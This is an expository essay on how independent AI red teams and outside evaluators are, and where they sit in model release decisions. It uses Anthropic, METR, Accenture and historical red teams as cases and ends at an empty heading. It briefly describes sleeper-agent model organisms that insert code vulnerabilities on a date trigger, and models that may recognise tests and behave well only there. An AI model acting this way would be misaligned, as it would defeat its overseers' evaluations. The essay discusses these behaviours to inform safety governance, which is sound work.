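# Independence and placement of adversarial red teams in AI release decisions

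## Red teams and the decision to release an AI model

A red team is a group whose job is to find faults in a system, plan or argument by taking the opposing side. Companies that develop large AI models employ red teams and also bring in outside evaluators to test the models. The findings inform the release decision, which is whether to make a model available and with what safeguards. Release includes giving the developer's own staff access, because a model that writes code and runs experiments inside the company can do harm before any customer uses it. The decision-maker is the person or body that must approve the release.

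A company pays its in-house red team to look for reasons not to release a model that most of the team's colleagues want to release. The effect of this work depends partly on the team's skill, but also on who hears the findings, what the team can do if nobody acts on them, and what its members risk by writing them down.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union.

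Military intelligence also came to use red teams to challenge its own side's thinking. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to challenge prevailing assumptions. The US Department of Defense created formal red teams after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers how to question the assumptions in a plan. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, cites the devil's advocate of the Roman Catholic Church, who argued against candidates for sainthood, as a much older precedent.

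Computer security adopted the practice of imitating an enemy. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had evaluators play the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to test their defences. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) still treats emulating an adversary as the defining feature of red teaming.

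Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Google DeepMind used a language model to write test cases that exposed bad behaviour, OpenAI had experts probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had crowdworkers write prompts that drew harmful answers. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", as Singh and colleagues recount.

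That definition no longer covers plans and arguments. Majumdar and colleagues see this as a loss because a team that tests only a finished model starts too late to question whether it should have been built that way. A security practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models"; it was to tell people that they needed a risk assessment. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance was involved in both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. But CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported a similarly narrow focus after a workshop with people from academia, government and industry, with most exercises examining one model apart from the systems around it.

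### Three jobs called red teaming

Within AI companies, "red teaming" covers attacking a model, measuring its dangerous capabilities, and challenging the argument that it is safe to release. The same people sometimes do all three, which makes the term more confusing.

A red team's most familiar job is attacking the model. Testers receive a list of things the model should not do and use different prompts to try to make it do them. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. As CSET put it, red teaming can establish that a weakness exists but not that none does. A clean result is stronger evidence that the safeguards hold if the testers searched hard, so a decision-maker needs to know how much effort went into the search. Anthropic has tried to measure that effort. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological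 weapons filters that would match all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal met in October.

Measuring dangerous capabilities means finding out what a model could do in the wrong hands, or on its own. A typical question is whether it would significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. Developers include thresholds of this kind in their safety frameworks, the published rules they use to assess severe risks and decide on development and release. Evaluators try to find the upper limit of a model's performance, whereas an attacker needs only one success. Their typical mistake is to stop short of that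 limit, which makes the model look safer than it is, as a lazy attack also does. In an October 2024 statement that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

The red team's remaining job is to target a risk report, a document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose and whether that risk is justified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight numbered claims in its case about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend). One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that pervades their behaviour. That claim is supported by four sub-claims, which draw on experience with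 earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training processes actually used, and an assessment of the models' behaviour.

A critic of such an argument can look for weak evidence behind a sub-claim, a danger missing from the list of claims, or supports that are less independent than they look. Suppose each of four supports has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is one in 625. If a single hidden flaw could undermine all of them, such as a model recognising tests and behaving well in them, that chance could be as high as one in five. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

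A careful reader with access to a developer's evidence can find weaknesses that jailbreaking the model would not reveal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research and found that the models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the conclusion about capabilities therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

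In an earlier trial, an internal team and an outside organization reviewed the same risk report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's deployed models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and the outside organization METR each saw evidence beyond the report, took part in several rounds of revision, and wrote a review. Both endorsed the overall assessment of risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their account of how harm might occur, and Anthropic changed parts of its model training. The stakes were low, however, because Anthropic's policy did not yet require the report (Anthropic, 2025) and the models were already in use, so neither reviewer had to delay a launch.

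Attacking the argument for release bears most directly on the decision, because the decision-maker accepts or rejects that argument. A jailbreak matters to the decision because it undermines one of the argument's premises, such as the claim that the filters will stop an amateur. Attacks and measurements provide evidence for and against such premises, but a company with plenty of both may still have nobody whose job is to ask whether the evidence as a whole supports the argument.

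### The course of a release

Developers differ, but a release typically starts with a candidate model and proceeds through tests, fixes, a risk report, internal review, a release decision, launch and monitoring. A red team can join at any of these stages, and the people it deals with there want different things.

The candidate is the version of a newly trained model that researchers put forward, usually after months of work, and they want to see it used. Majumdar and colleagues would have a red team start well before the candidate exists, while planners can still change course easily. Other researchers may want to use the candidate in their own work immediately, so the first release decision is often about internal use. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models in research on their successors, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the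 release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Testers then attack the candidate model and measure what it can do. They want time for this work, while product managers want a release date. Testers also want a version without safeguards for comparison, which CSET suggests including whenever the aim is to learn how well the safeguards work.

Engineers respond to the findings by retraining the model or adding filters. A small code change can often fix an ordinary software flaw, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Often engineers can only make an attack harder. Whoever built the fix would like to call the problem solved, so it helps to have the red team return at this stage and check whether the fix stops a whole class of attacks or only the prompt that exposed the weakness.

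Subject experts draft the risk report from the results. They know the evidence best, but they also want a coherent case, which gives them a reason to treat an awkward result as a detail. The red team has a stake in how the report words its findings. For example, saying that four testers found no way past the filters in three days supports a weaker conclusion than saying only that testers found no way past them.

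Internal review is the natural stage for challenging the report's argument. Reviewers want the underlying data and written answers, while the report's writers want to finish, and the sales staff may already have promised customers a launch. The decision-maker then weighs the report and the criticism against the value of the release and competitors' moves. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide after receiving the internal feedback. A red team may contribute its view to the decision, or the release may require its consent.

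A launch brings paying customers and far more attackers than any red team has members. A limited first release lets red teamers learn how people use the model while the developer can still hold back a wider release. Holding back has drawbacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" in the November essay that announced the company's pause in general releases of new advanced models.

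After launch, monitoring staff look for misuse and new jailbreaks, and a red team can test whether the premises of the risk report still hold. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described Anthropic's disclosure in its August report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Attacking the filters harder would not have revealed this gap, because finding it required checking where they were running.

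The stages also do not always happen in order. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months rather than with each model, and adds a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A developer can therefore release a model on the basis of an argument it wrote for an earlier one. A red team can then usefully check whether the old argument covers the new model.

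### The three lines model

Companies outside AI commonly use the three lines model to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them. The first line does the work and manages its risks day to day. The second line, made up of staff such as risk and compliance specialists, checks that work but does not do it. The third line is internal audit. According to the Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence*, internal audit sits outside the risk management of the other two lines, and it takes its tasks from and reports to the board or the board's audit committee. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the model to AI developers.

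Where a red team belongs depends on its job. Testers who sit with the safeguards engineers and help fix what they break are part of the first line. Specialists who measure capabilities or criticise the risk report, but build nothing, look like a second line. A team that examines the whole process on the board's behalf would resemble internal audit. Combining these roles in one team is a problem because red teamers who design a filter and later judge whether it suffices are reviewing their own work. The Chartered IIA's *Explained* accepts that some organisations blend the first and second lines, but notes that financial regulators insist on a clear division.

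Under this scheme, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) counts the second line as part of management, so a red team placed there still answers indirectly to executives who may want the launch. Internal auditors, who form the third line, evaluate how well controls work and advise on improving them, which is different from approving a particular product on a particular day. A red team in the third line would therefore have access to the board without necessarily having a role in the release schedule.

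### Reporting line, power and employment

Any developer with a red team faces three questions about the team's independence, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whom the team should report to. The second is whether it should have an advisory role, meaning a right to be heard before the decision, or a veto, meaning the power to stop a release that the decision-maker wants. The third is how being on the developer's payroll changes what the team's members find and what they are willing to say.

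Suppose the red teams at two developers each discover, a week before launch, that the filter against weapons questions fails when the user writes in Welsh. At the first company, the red team reports to the board and its members have secure contracts. They send the board a blunt memo. The chief executive, who alone decides on releases, launches on schedule, and the directors discuss the memo at their next quarterly meeting. At the second company, no model can be released without the signature of the red team's head. She reports to the head of product, who sets her bonus and is drawing up a list of teams to cut. She describes the problem as minor and signs.

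## What makes a red team independent

A reviewer is independent to the degree that the people who want the release cannot control the reviewer's scope, findings, pay or career. A reviewer can hold a veto and still have very little independence, as the red-team head who signed off on the faulty Welsh filter did. The team at the other company was independent but had no veto.

The definition covers several kinds of control, so two people can agree on all the facts about a team and still disagree about whether it is independent. One may be thinking of who pays the team, and the other of who its members' friends are.

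### The parts of independence

A reporting line is the chain of people who assign a team's work, appraise it and receive its findings. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes rules for boards that want a red team to attack a company's AI strategy before they approve it. Under those rules, a red team that reports to the strategy's owner is compromised. In a model release, the equivalent of the owner is whoever is pushing for the launch, often the head of product or research.

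Whoever pays for a review can usually decline to pay for the next one, so the source of money matters even when the fee is fixed in advance. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund as a remedy, which the leading developers would all pay into. Some evaluators rely on donations, but the donors may have ties to developers. The nonprofit Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees and publishes what share of its revenue they provide. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, with no restrictions on how the money was used.

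Career security concerns what happens to reviewers after they deliver bad news. The threat of dismissal can influence a reviewer, but so can a job offer. METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, ahead of the company's planned stock market listing, while one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, uses the case to criticise AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. AEF-1's checklist covers staff who work for the developer while evaluating it, so METR could correctly answer "No" despite the job talks. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

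Control of scope and method means choosing the questions, the tests and the time available. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. Under AEF-1's guidance, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed in a statement, described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that it narrowed its assessment and in the end got four days. The timetable limited what SecureBio could conclude, without anyone needing to change its findings.

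A red team also needs some secrecy to control its methods. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluator without privacy from the developer is hard to trust as independent. A developer who can see the tests can prepare the model for them. Security drills can be compromised in the same way. In January 2004, the US Department of Energy's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the planned mock attacks before a June 2003 drill. The inspector general considered the drill's results unreliable.

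Independence depends partly on access to evidence, because a developer that decides what a reviewer sees influences what the reviewer can conclude, even if it has no other control over them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Evaluators who hope to be given access again also have a reason to soften their criticism. Employees normally have much better access than outsiders.

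A red team's freedom to report depends on who can edit, delay or suppress its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR could therefore reject any change, but readers could not see which changes it had accepted.

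The remaining part is independence of mind, which means that a reviewer forms her own judgement instead of absorbing that of the people under review. The international code of ethics for accountants distinguishes it from independence in appearance, which is what a well-informed outsider would infer from the visible facts. A professor with tenure, private funding and full access could still lack independence of mind, for instance if she taught the model's builders and finds their assumptions natural. She would then tend to make mistakes on the same cases as they do, and her review would add little protection. No contract can guarantee independence of mind, so rules about friendship, shared homes and past employers are indirect attempts to secure it.

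### Three lists of criteria

Anthropic, a group of evaluators and researchers, and Janssen have each published criteria for independence. They wrote them for different purposes.

Section 3.6.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) sets criteria for the outside organisations that review the company's risk reports. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests mislead. They also need incentives to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not have a family or romantic relationship, or share a home, with anyone at Anthropic. The company consults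 its board on the choice and needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

The second list concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18 that calls for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, the evaluating organisation should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any reward that depends on its findings. The signatories also want protection against retaliation, including funding that continues even if a report is unflattering.

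Janssen lists six conditions, any one of which is enough to compromise a red team. One is the team's reporting line. The others are that management can narrow the scope after commissioning the work, that the team has a financial interest in the plan going ahead, that management can edit findings before the board sees them, that the team cannot report a refusal of access as a finding, and that the same party both advocates the strategy and attacks it.

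The table compares the lists with the parts of independence. The Anthropic column includes the rules next to section 3.6.1, which cover the reviewers' access and right to publish.

| Part | Anthropic | AI Evaluator Forum | Janssen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Conflict rules extend to the reviewer's superiors | No ownership or governance by AI companies; direct contact with boards | Not to the strategy's owner |
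| Source of money | No financial interest in Anthropic; not wholly dependent on AI companies | No other significant business; no pay contingent on findings | No financial interest in the plan |
| Career security | No rule | Protection from retaliation | No rule |
| Scope and method | Anthropic sets the topics | Protection when choosing reasonable methods | Management cannot narrow the scope |
| Access to evidence | Risk report with only legally necessary redactions | Equal to highly privileged staff | Refusals count as findings |
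| Freedom to report | Public, except confidential information | Full editorial control, limited redactions | Management cannot edit findings |
| Independence of mind | Expertise; no family, romantic or household ties | Several evaluators with differing viewpoints | Advocate and critic are different parties |

Anthropic's list is the most specific about personal ties, but it covers only the closest ones. It leaves out friendships, former jobs at Anthropic and talks about future ones. It also leaves out a donor's stake in the company, unless the donor has authority over the reviewers. The criteria allow Anthropic to pay its reviewers, and they do not apply to employees who give internal feedback on the same risk report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set a stricter definition, under which evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it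 financially or operationally.

The letter gives the broadest list of conditions but is vague about conflicts of interest, which it says evaluators should "disclose and mitigate". The signatories point to AEF-1 as an example, but Bak-Coleman found the gap over job talks in AEF-1, along with others over past consulting and donors' holdings. The letter does not rule out a flat fee from the developer. The signatories include the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, both signing in a personal capacity, so evaluators helped set conditions that they would have to meet.

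Janssen's six conditions don't cover careers or personal ties, so a red team could satisfy all six even if its members expect to work for the strategy's owner next year. Janssen also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme in real boardrooms. It is still the most useful list for a red team on the developer's payroll, because none of the conditions requires the team to be outsiders. The financial condition is the obstacle for such a team, since a red teamer who holds the developer's shares has an interest in a successful launch, even if her boss has none.

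The lists contain less about reviewers who have a reason to make the developer look bad. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman found no evidence of whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. The letter comes closest to covering this case because it rules out ownership by any leading AI company, but it doesn't specify whether a minority stake counts as ownership.

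### An employed team reviewing its colleagues

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which reviewed the company's pilot sabotage report, is an example of an employed team. It did well on access, and it also did well on freedom to report, since Anthropic published its review, including the team's doubts. It fails Anthropic's criteria for outsiders on money and careers because Anthropic pays its members' salaries. Independence of mind is harder to judge. Colleagues of the people who wrote a risk report may understand it better than any outsider, but they may also have stopped noticing its assumptions.

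Rules can partly protect an employed reviewer's career. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and sends complaints about the officer in charge of the policy to a board member as well. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But the reporting channel is for noncompliance, so a red teamer who thinks a risk estimate is too low has no grounds to use it if the report containing the estimate followed every procedure.

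Such protection can feel uncertain. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals made other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them.

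### Accenture, paid by the developer and in business with it

On the day the open letter appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic pays for Accenture's part directly but said that the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

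Accenture and Anthropic were already partners. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group to sell and install Claude for corporate clients and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it, according to TechInformed's *Accenture Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30000 employee training program*. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter's signatories want to exclude. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation work did not mention the potential conflict.

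The fee may be a smaller problem than the joint business. Accenture's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $70 billion. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each would add about 0.3% to that. Accenture does not depend on one client for survival, and by that measure it is safer than a small evaluator whose whole reputation rests on access to a few developers. But the contract could matter a great deal to Faculty, a much smaller unit. The joint business also gives Accenture a reason to want Claude to sell. A finding that delayed a new model would disappoint the evaluators' colleagues, who might have promised the model to clients.

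Anthropic's criteria for reviewers of its risk reports don't define "financial interest", so whether Accenture would qualify depends on whether the term covers a share in the business of selling Claude. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by having Faculty report to someone at Accenture with no responsibility for the joint business. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* describes Accenture's plan to evaluate other developers too. That work would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic but wouldn't change the parent company's interest in Claude.

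### METR, unpaid but well connected

METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its team embedded at Anthropic can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. Critics object to METR's people and donors.

METR works out of Constellation, a research centre in California that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees, NPR reported. METR disclosed these personal ties, so they are not in dispute. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff came from Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw if they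 had to meet the legal independence standard for auditors, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

That argument is strong if the relationships are of this kind. METR's phrase "close personal relationships" could mean marriages or friendships, and Anthropic's own criteria would exclude a reviewer for a marriage but not for a friendship. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against potential bias. Few people have those skills. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in assuring the safety of complex systems, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under review.

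Gyges also complains that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Understaffing limits what METR can find but doesn't affect who controls it. Anthropic's power to revoke access does affect METR's independence, because METR may want to keep that access.

The writer Kevin Bass claims that METR relies on funding from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without endorsing it. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he does not benefit from them personally. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the organisation did not receive the shares. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has also questioned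 METR's links with Anthropic's investors.

For such a chain to bias a review, METR would have to depend on a donor whose wealth or grant-making budget depends on Anthropic's value. The donor would also have to be willing to punish a harsh report, or METR would have to fear that it was. There is public evidence for the Anthropic holding, but neither Bass's claim nor the replies establish a threat or a fear of one. METR also has other donors, including the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, so it has less reason to fear a threat from any one of them. The personal ties are therefore a better-founded worry than the donors. METR could address both by disclosing the relevant relationships and holdings and keeping the people involved off the affected reviews.

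### Wackenhut, on both sides of the fence

Guards at US nuclear power plants must periodically defend against a mock attack. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half the plants. In September of that year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the arrangement raised questions about the attackers' independence.

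A successful attack on a plant that Wackenhut guarded would embarrass the company in front of its customer, while success at a plant guarded by a competitor might win it a contract. Wackenhut therefore had a reason to attack less aggressively at the plants it guarded than at those guarded by competitors, and the results would not have been comparable even if each drill looked realistic. Under Janssen's condition about a single party on both sides, the attackers were compromised at the plants their employer guarded.

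The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, still planned the exercises and judged the results, and Wackenhut managed the attackers separately from its guards. In 2005 Congress required the commission to mitigate conflicts of interest in the drills. These safeguards stop a company from choosing an easy scenario or marking its own work, but they do less to ensure that the attackers try hard. A judge can see that the attackers failed to reach the reactor's vital equipment, but can't always tell whether they tried as hard as a real enemy would. The same doubt applies when an AI red team finds no problems.

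### Whether an employed team can be independent

The argument that it cannot is short:

1. A reviewer is independent only if nobody who wants the release controls the reviewer's pay or career.
2. A developer's executives want its models released.
3. The executives control the pay and careers of everyone the developer employs.
4. So no employed red team is independent.

The second premise is generally true. Executives sometimes hold a model back, as Anthropic did with its general releases in November 2026, but they lose by it, and a red team cannot count on them to do so. The third premise describes most companies, though a company can change it. A board committee could set the red team's budget and pay, and could require its own consent before anyone dismisses the team's head. That would weaken the executives' control, but the team would still own shares in the company. To remove that financial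 interest too, the developer would have to pay its red teamers in cash or in some other form that does not gain value from a launch.

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, which treats independence as something a reviewer either has or lacks. Applied consistently, this premise disqualifies many reviewers besides employees, including Accenture, which Anthropic pays, and ordinary financial auditors, whose fees come from the companies they audit. It would disqualify even METR if it covered personal ties and the hope of future access. Almost no reviewer meets this standard, so it does little to help a developer choose between imperfect ones.

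Defenders of employed teams reply that independence comes in degrees. For example, Bak-Coleman notes that on guideline panels of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, an expert with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations the tie affects. This lets the panel use the expert's knowledge while limiting the influence of the conflict of interest.

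The reply is right, but whether a team with six of the seven parts is nearly independent depends on which part is missing. If management can rewrite the findings, it controls the report, however brave the red team is. A narrow scope or missing evidence can spoil a review just as thoroughly. Dependence on the developer for pay and promotion, by contrast, puts pressure on reviewers that some of them resist. A later section examines the evidence on how much that pressure changes what they report.

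An employed red team depends on its developer for money and careers, and the developer can reduce this dependence but can hardly eliminate it. The developer can grant the other protections in writing: a fixed scope, full access, a right to record refusals, and findings that nobody in management may edit. If it withholds them, their absence is a stronger reason to doubt the team's report than the team's employment.

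## Whom the red team reports to, and when it is consulted

A red team's placement is its position in the reporting line and in the release timetable. Companies usually keep the same reporting line for years but set a new timetable for each model. A good position in one can be worth little without a good position in the other. For example, a team that reports to the board has no influence on a launch if it first sees the model on launch day.

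### Four places in the organisation

A developer can put a red team inside the product team, in a separate safety team, directly under the chief executive, or under a committee of the board. The choice affects what the team learns, how fast its findings reach the decision-maker, and who can filter them on the way.

A red teamer inside the product team would probably find the flaw early. She attends the planning meetings and hears an engineer mention that the filter's training examples were nearly all in English, a detail that might never appear in a finished document. The engineer can start on a fix that afternoon. But the chief executive hears about the flaw only if the head of product, who has a launch date to defend, passes it on. He can weaken the finding without lying, by listing it among forty known limitations or scheduling the repair for the next version. He can also assign the red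 teamer to other work next month.

The head of a separate safety team depends less on an on-time launch for her success. Red teamers there miss some of the office talk, but they can have the same access to the model, and their findings may pass through only one manager before reaching the chief executive. This arrangement is weakest when they test the safety team's own work. If that team also built the Welsh filter, its head has a reason to defend the filter even if she does not care about the launch.

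A red team that reports directly to the chief executive can get a finding to him within the hour. But he can also easily suppress it, because the directors may never learn of it. His time is short, so a team head who gets half an hour with him each month has to leave some problems out. Engineers may also become guarded around colleagues who have direct access to him.

If the red team reports to a board committee, executives cannot easily keep a finding from the directors, and the committee can protect the team's pay and budget. But directors work part-time and may meet only a few times a year, so a flaw discovered a week before launch needs a committee chair who will take a phone call and is willing to confront the chief executive about it. The team may also learn less, since staff can come to see its members as inspectors and answer only the questions they ask.

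Internal auditors commonly have two bosses. The board's audit committee approves their plan and budget and has a say in who leads them and what that person is paid, while an executive handles everyday administration. A red team with the same arrangement could stay close to the engineers while the committee protected the red teamers' careers. The team would still need an agreed way to reach a director between meetings.

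### From draft to decision at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most developers about a red team that attacks arguments. Evan Hubinger started the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team in early 2024 to challenge Anthropic's alignment techniques and evaluations, and to show by experiment how they could fail. The team's job was to ask whether the tests Anthropic uses to determine when its policy calls for stronger safeguards, and the commitments attached to those tests, would be enough. Its mandate did not include running the tests.

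By October of that year the team also had a formal role in decisions. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) explained that the team carried out the internal review required by version 2.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and called it a "second line of defense". Colleagues in the first line ran the evaluations and built the safeguards, and Hubinger's team looked for weaknesses in their reports before the executives decided. Hubinger also invited anyone with concerns about Anthropic's safety practices to bring them to him, which gives the team a source of information independent of the people who write the reports.

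The team also does research using "model organisms", AI models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. The name comes from the mice and other species that biologists study in place of people. In the team's best-known experiment, models wrote vulnerabilities into code when the date appeared to be the following year, and kept doing so after standard safety training. Hubinger thinks a developer that has an argument for the safety of its systems can use model organisms to test it, and that if the developer has no such argument, they are evidence of danger that might persuade people to pause.

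Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Section 3.4 of the version in force since July 2026 sets out how a risk report leads to a decision:

1. Internal subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Anthropic asks for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It may revise the report in response, and it usually consults trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, receive the report together with the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development.
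4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

This sequence gives critics some protection because the feedback accompanies the report to the executives and then to the board and the Trust, so a red teamer does not have to bypass anyone for the directors to see an objection. But Anthropic does not specify who compiles the feedback or whether it must stay in the reviewers' own words. The board and the Trust also normally receive it after the decision, so customers may already be using the model when they ask why the executives overrode an objection.

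The order changes when what the policy calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic might conclude that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, yet justify its own release partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger competitors' models create anyway. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report in these cases.

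This gives a red team some indirect influence. Suppose the draft describes the risk as low, but the team persuades the two executives that it is high. If they still want to release the model, they might need to rely on the comparison with competitors, which would send the decision to the board and the Trust. However, somebody has to judge whether the comparison plays a "major role", and that may fall to the officer, whose duties include interpreting the policy.

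Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, has been the officer since at least November 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he writes that he leads much of the company's safety work. One of the two people who judge the risk report therefore runs some of the work it assesses. He presumably understands that work better than an outsider and may be harder to fool about it, but he also has more reason to believe that it succeeded. The policy doesn't specify whom the Alignment Stress-Testing team reports to. If its head reports to McCandlish, the team is reviewing its boss's work as well as its colleagues'.

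The policy does not secure the team's own role either. Section 3.4 requires internal feedback but does not specify which team must give it. The team was still reviewing reports in 2026. METR (2026) saw a draft of the team's review of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave METR the passages it had removed from the public risk update on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. But an executive could ask someone else for feedback and still comply with the policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle, and leaving the reviewer unspecified is an example of it.

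Several other arrangements make it harder to suppress a criticism. METR (2025) disclosed that it had also received the team's unredacted draft on the 2025 pilot report, which would let it notice if the final version were milder. Anthropic also shares the complete risk report with at least 200 employees, any of whom may object to it. Until July 2026 the policy promised the complete text to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with a few redactions. The company attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Since April 2026, as Anthropic announced, the Trust has had a right to regular briefings and can ask for an outside review, so it can learn of problems without waiting for the executives to notify it.

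### What other developers disclose

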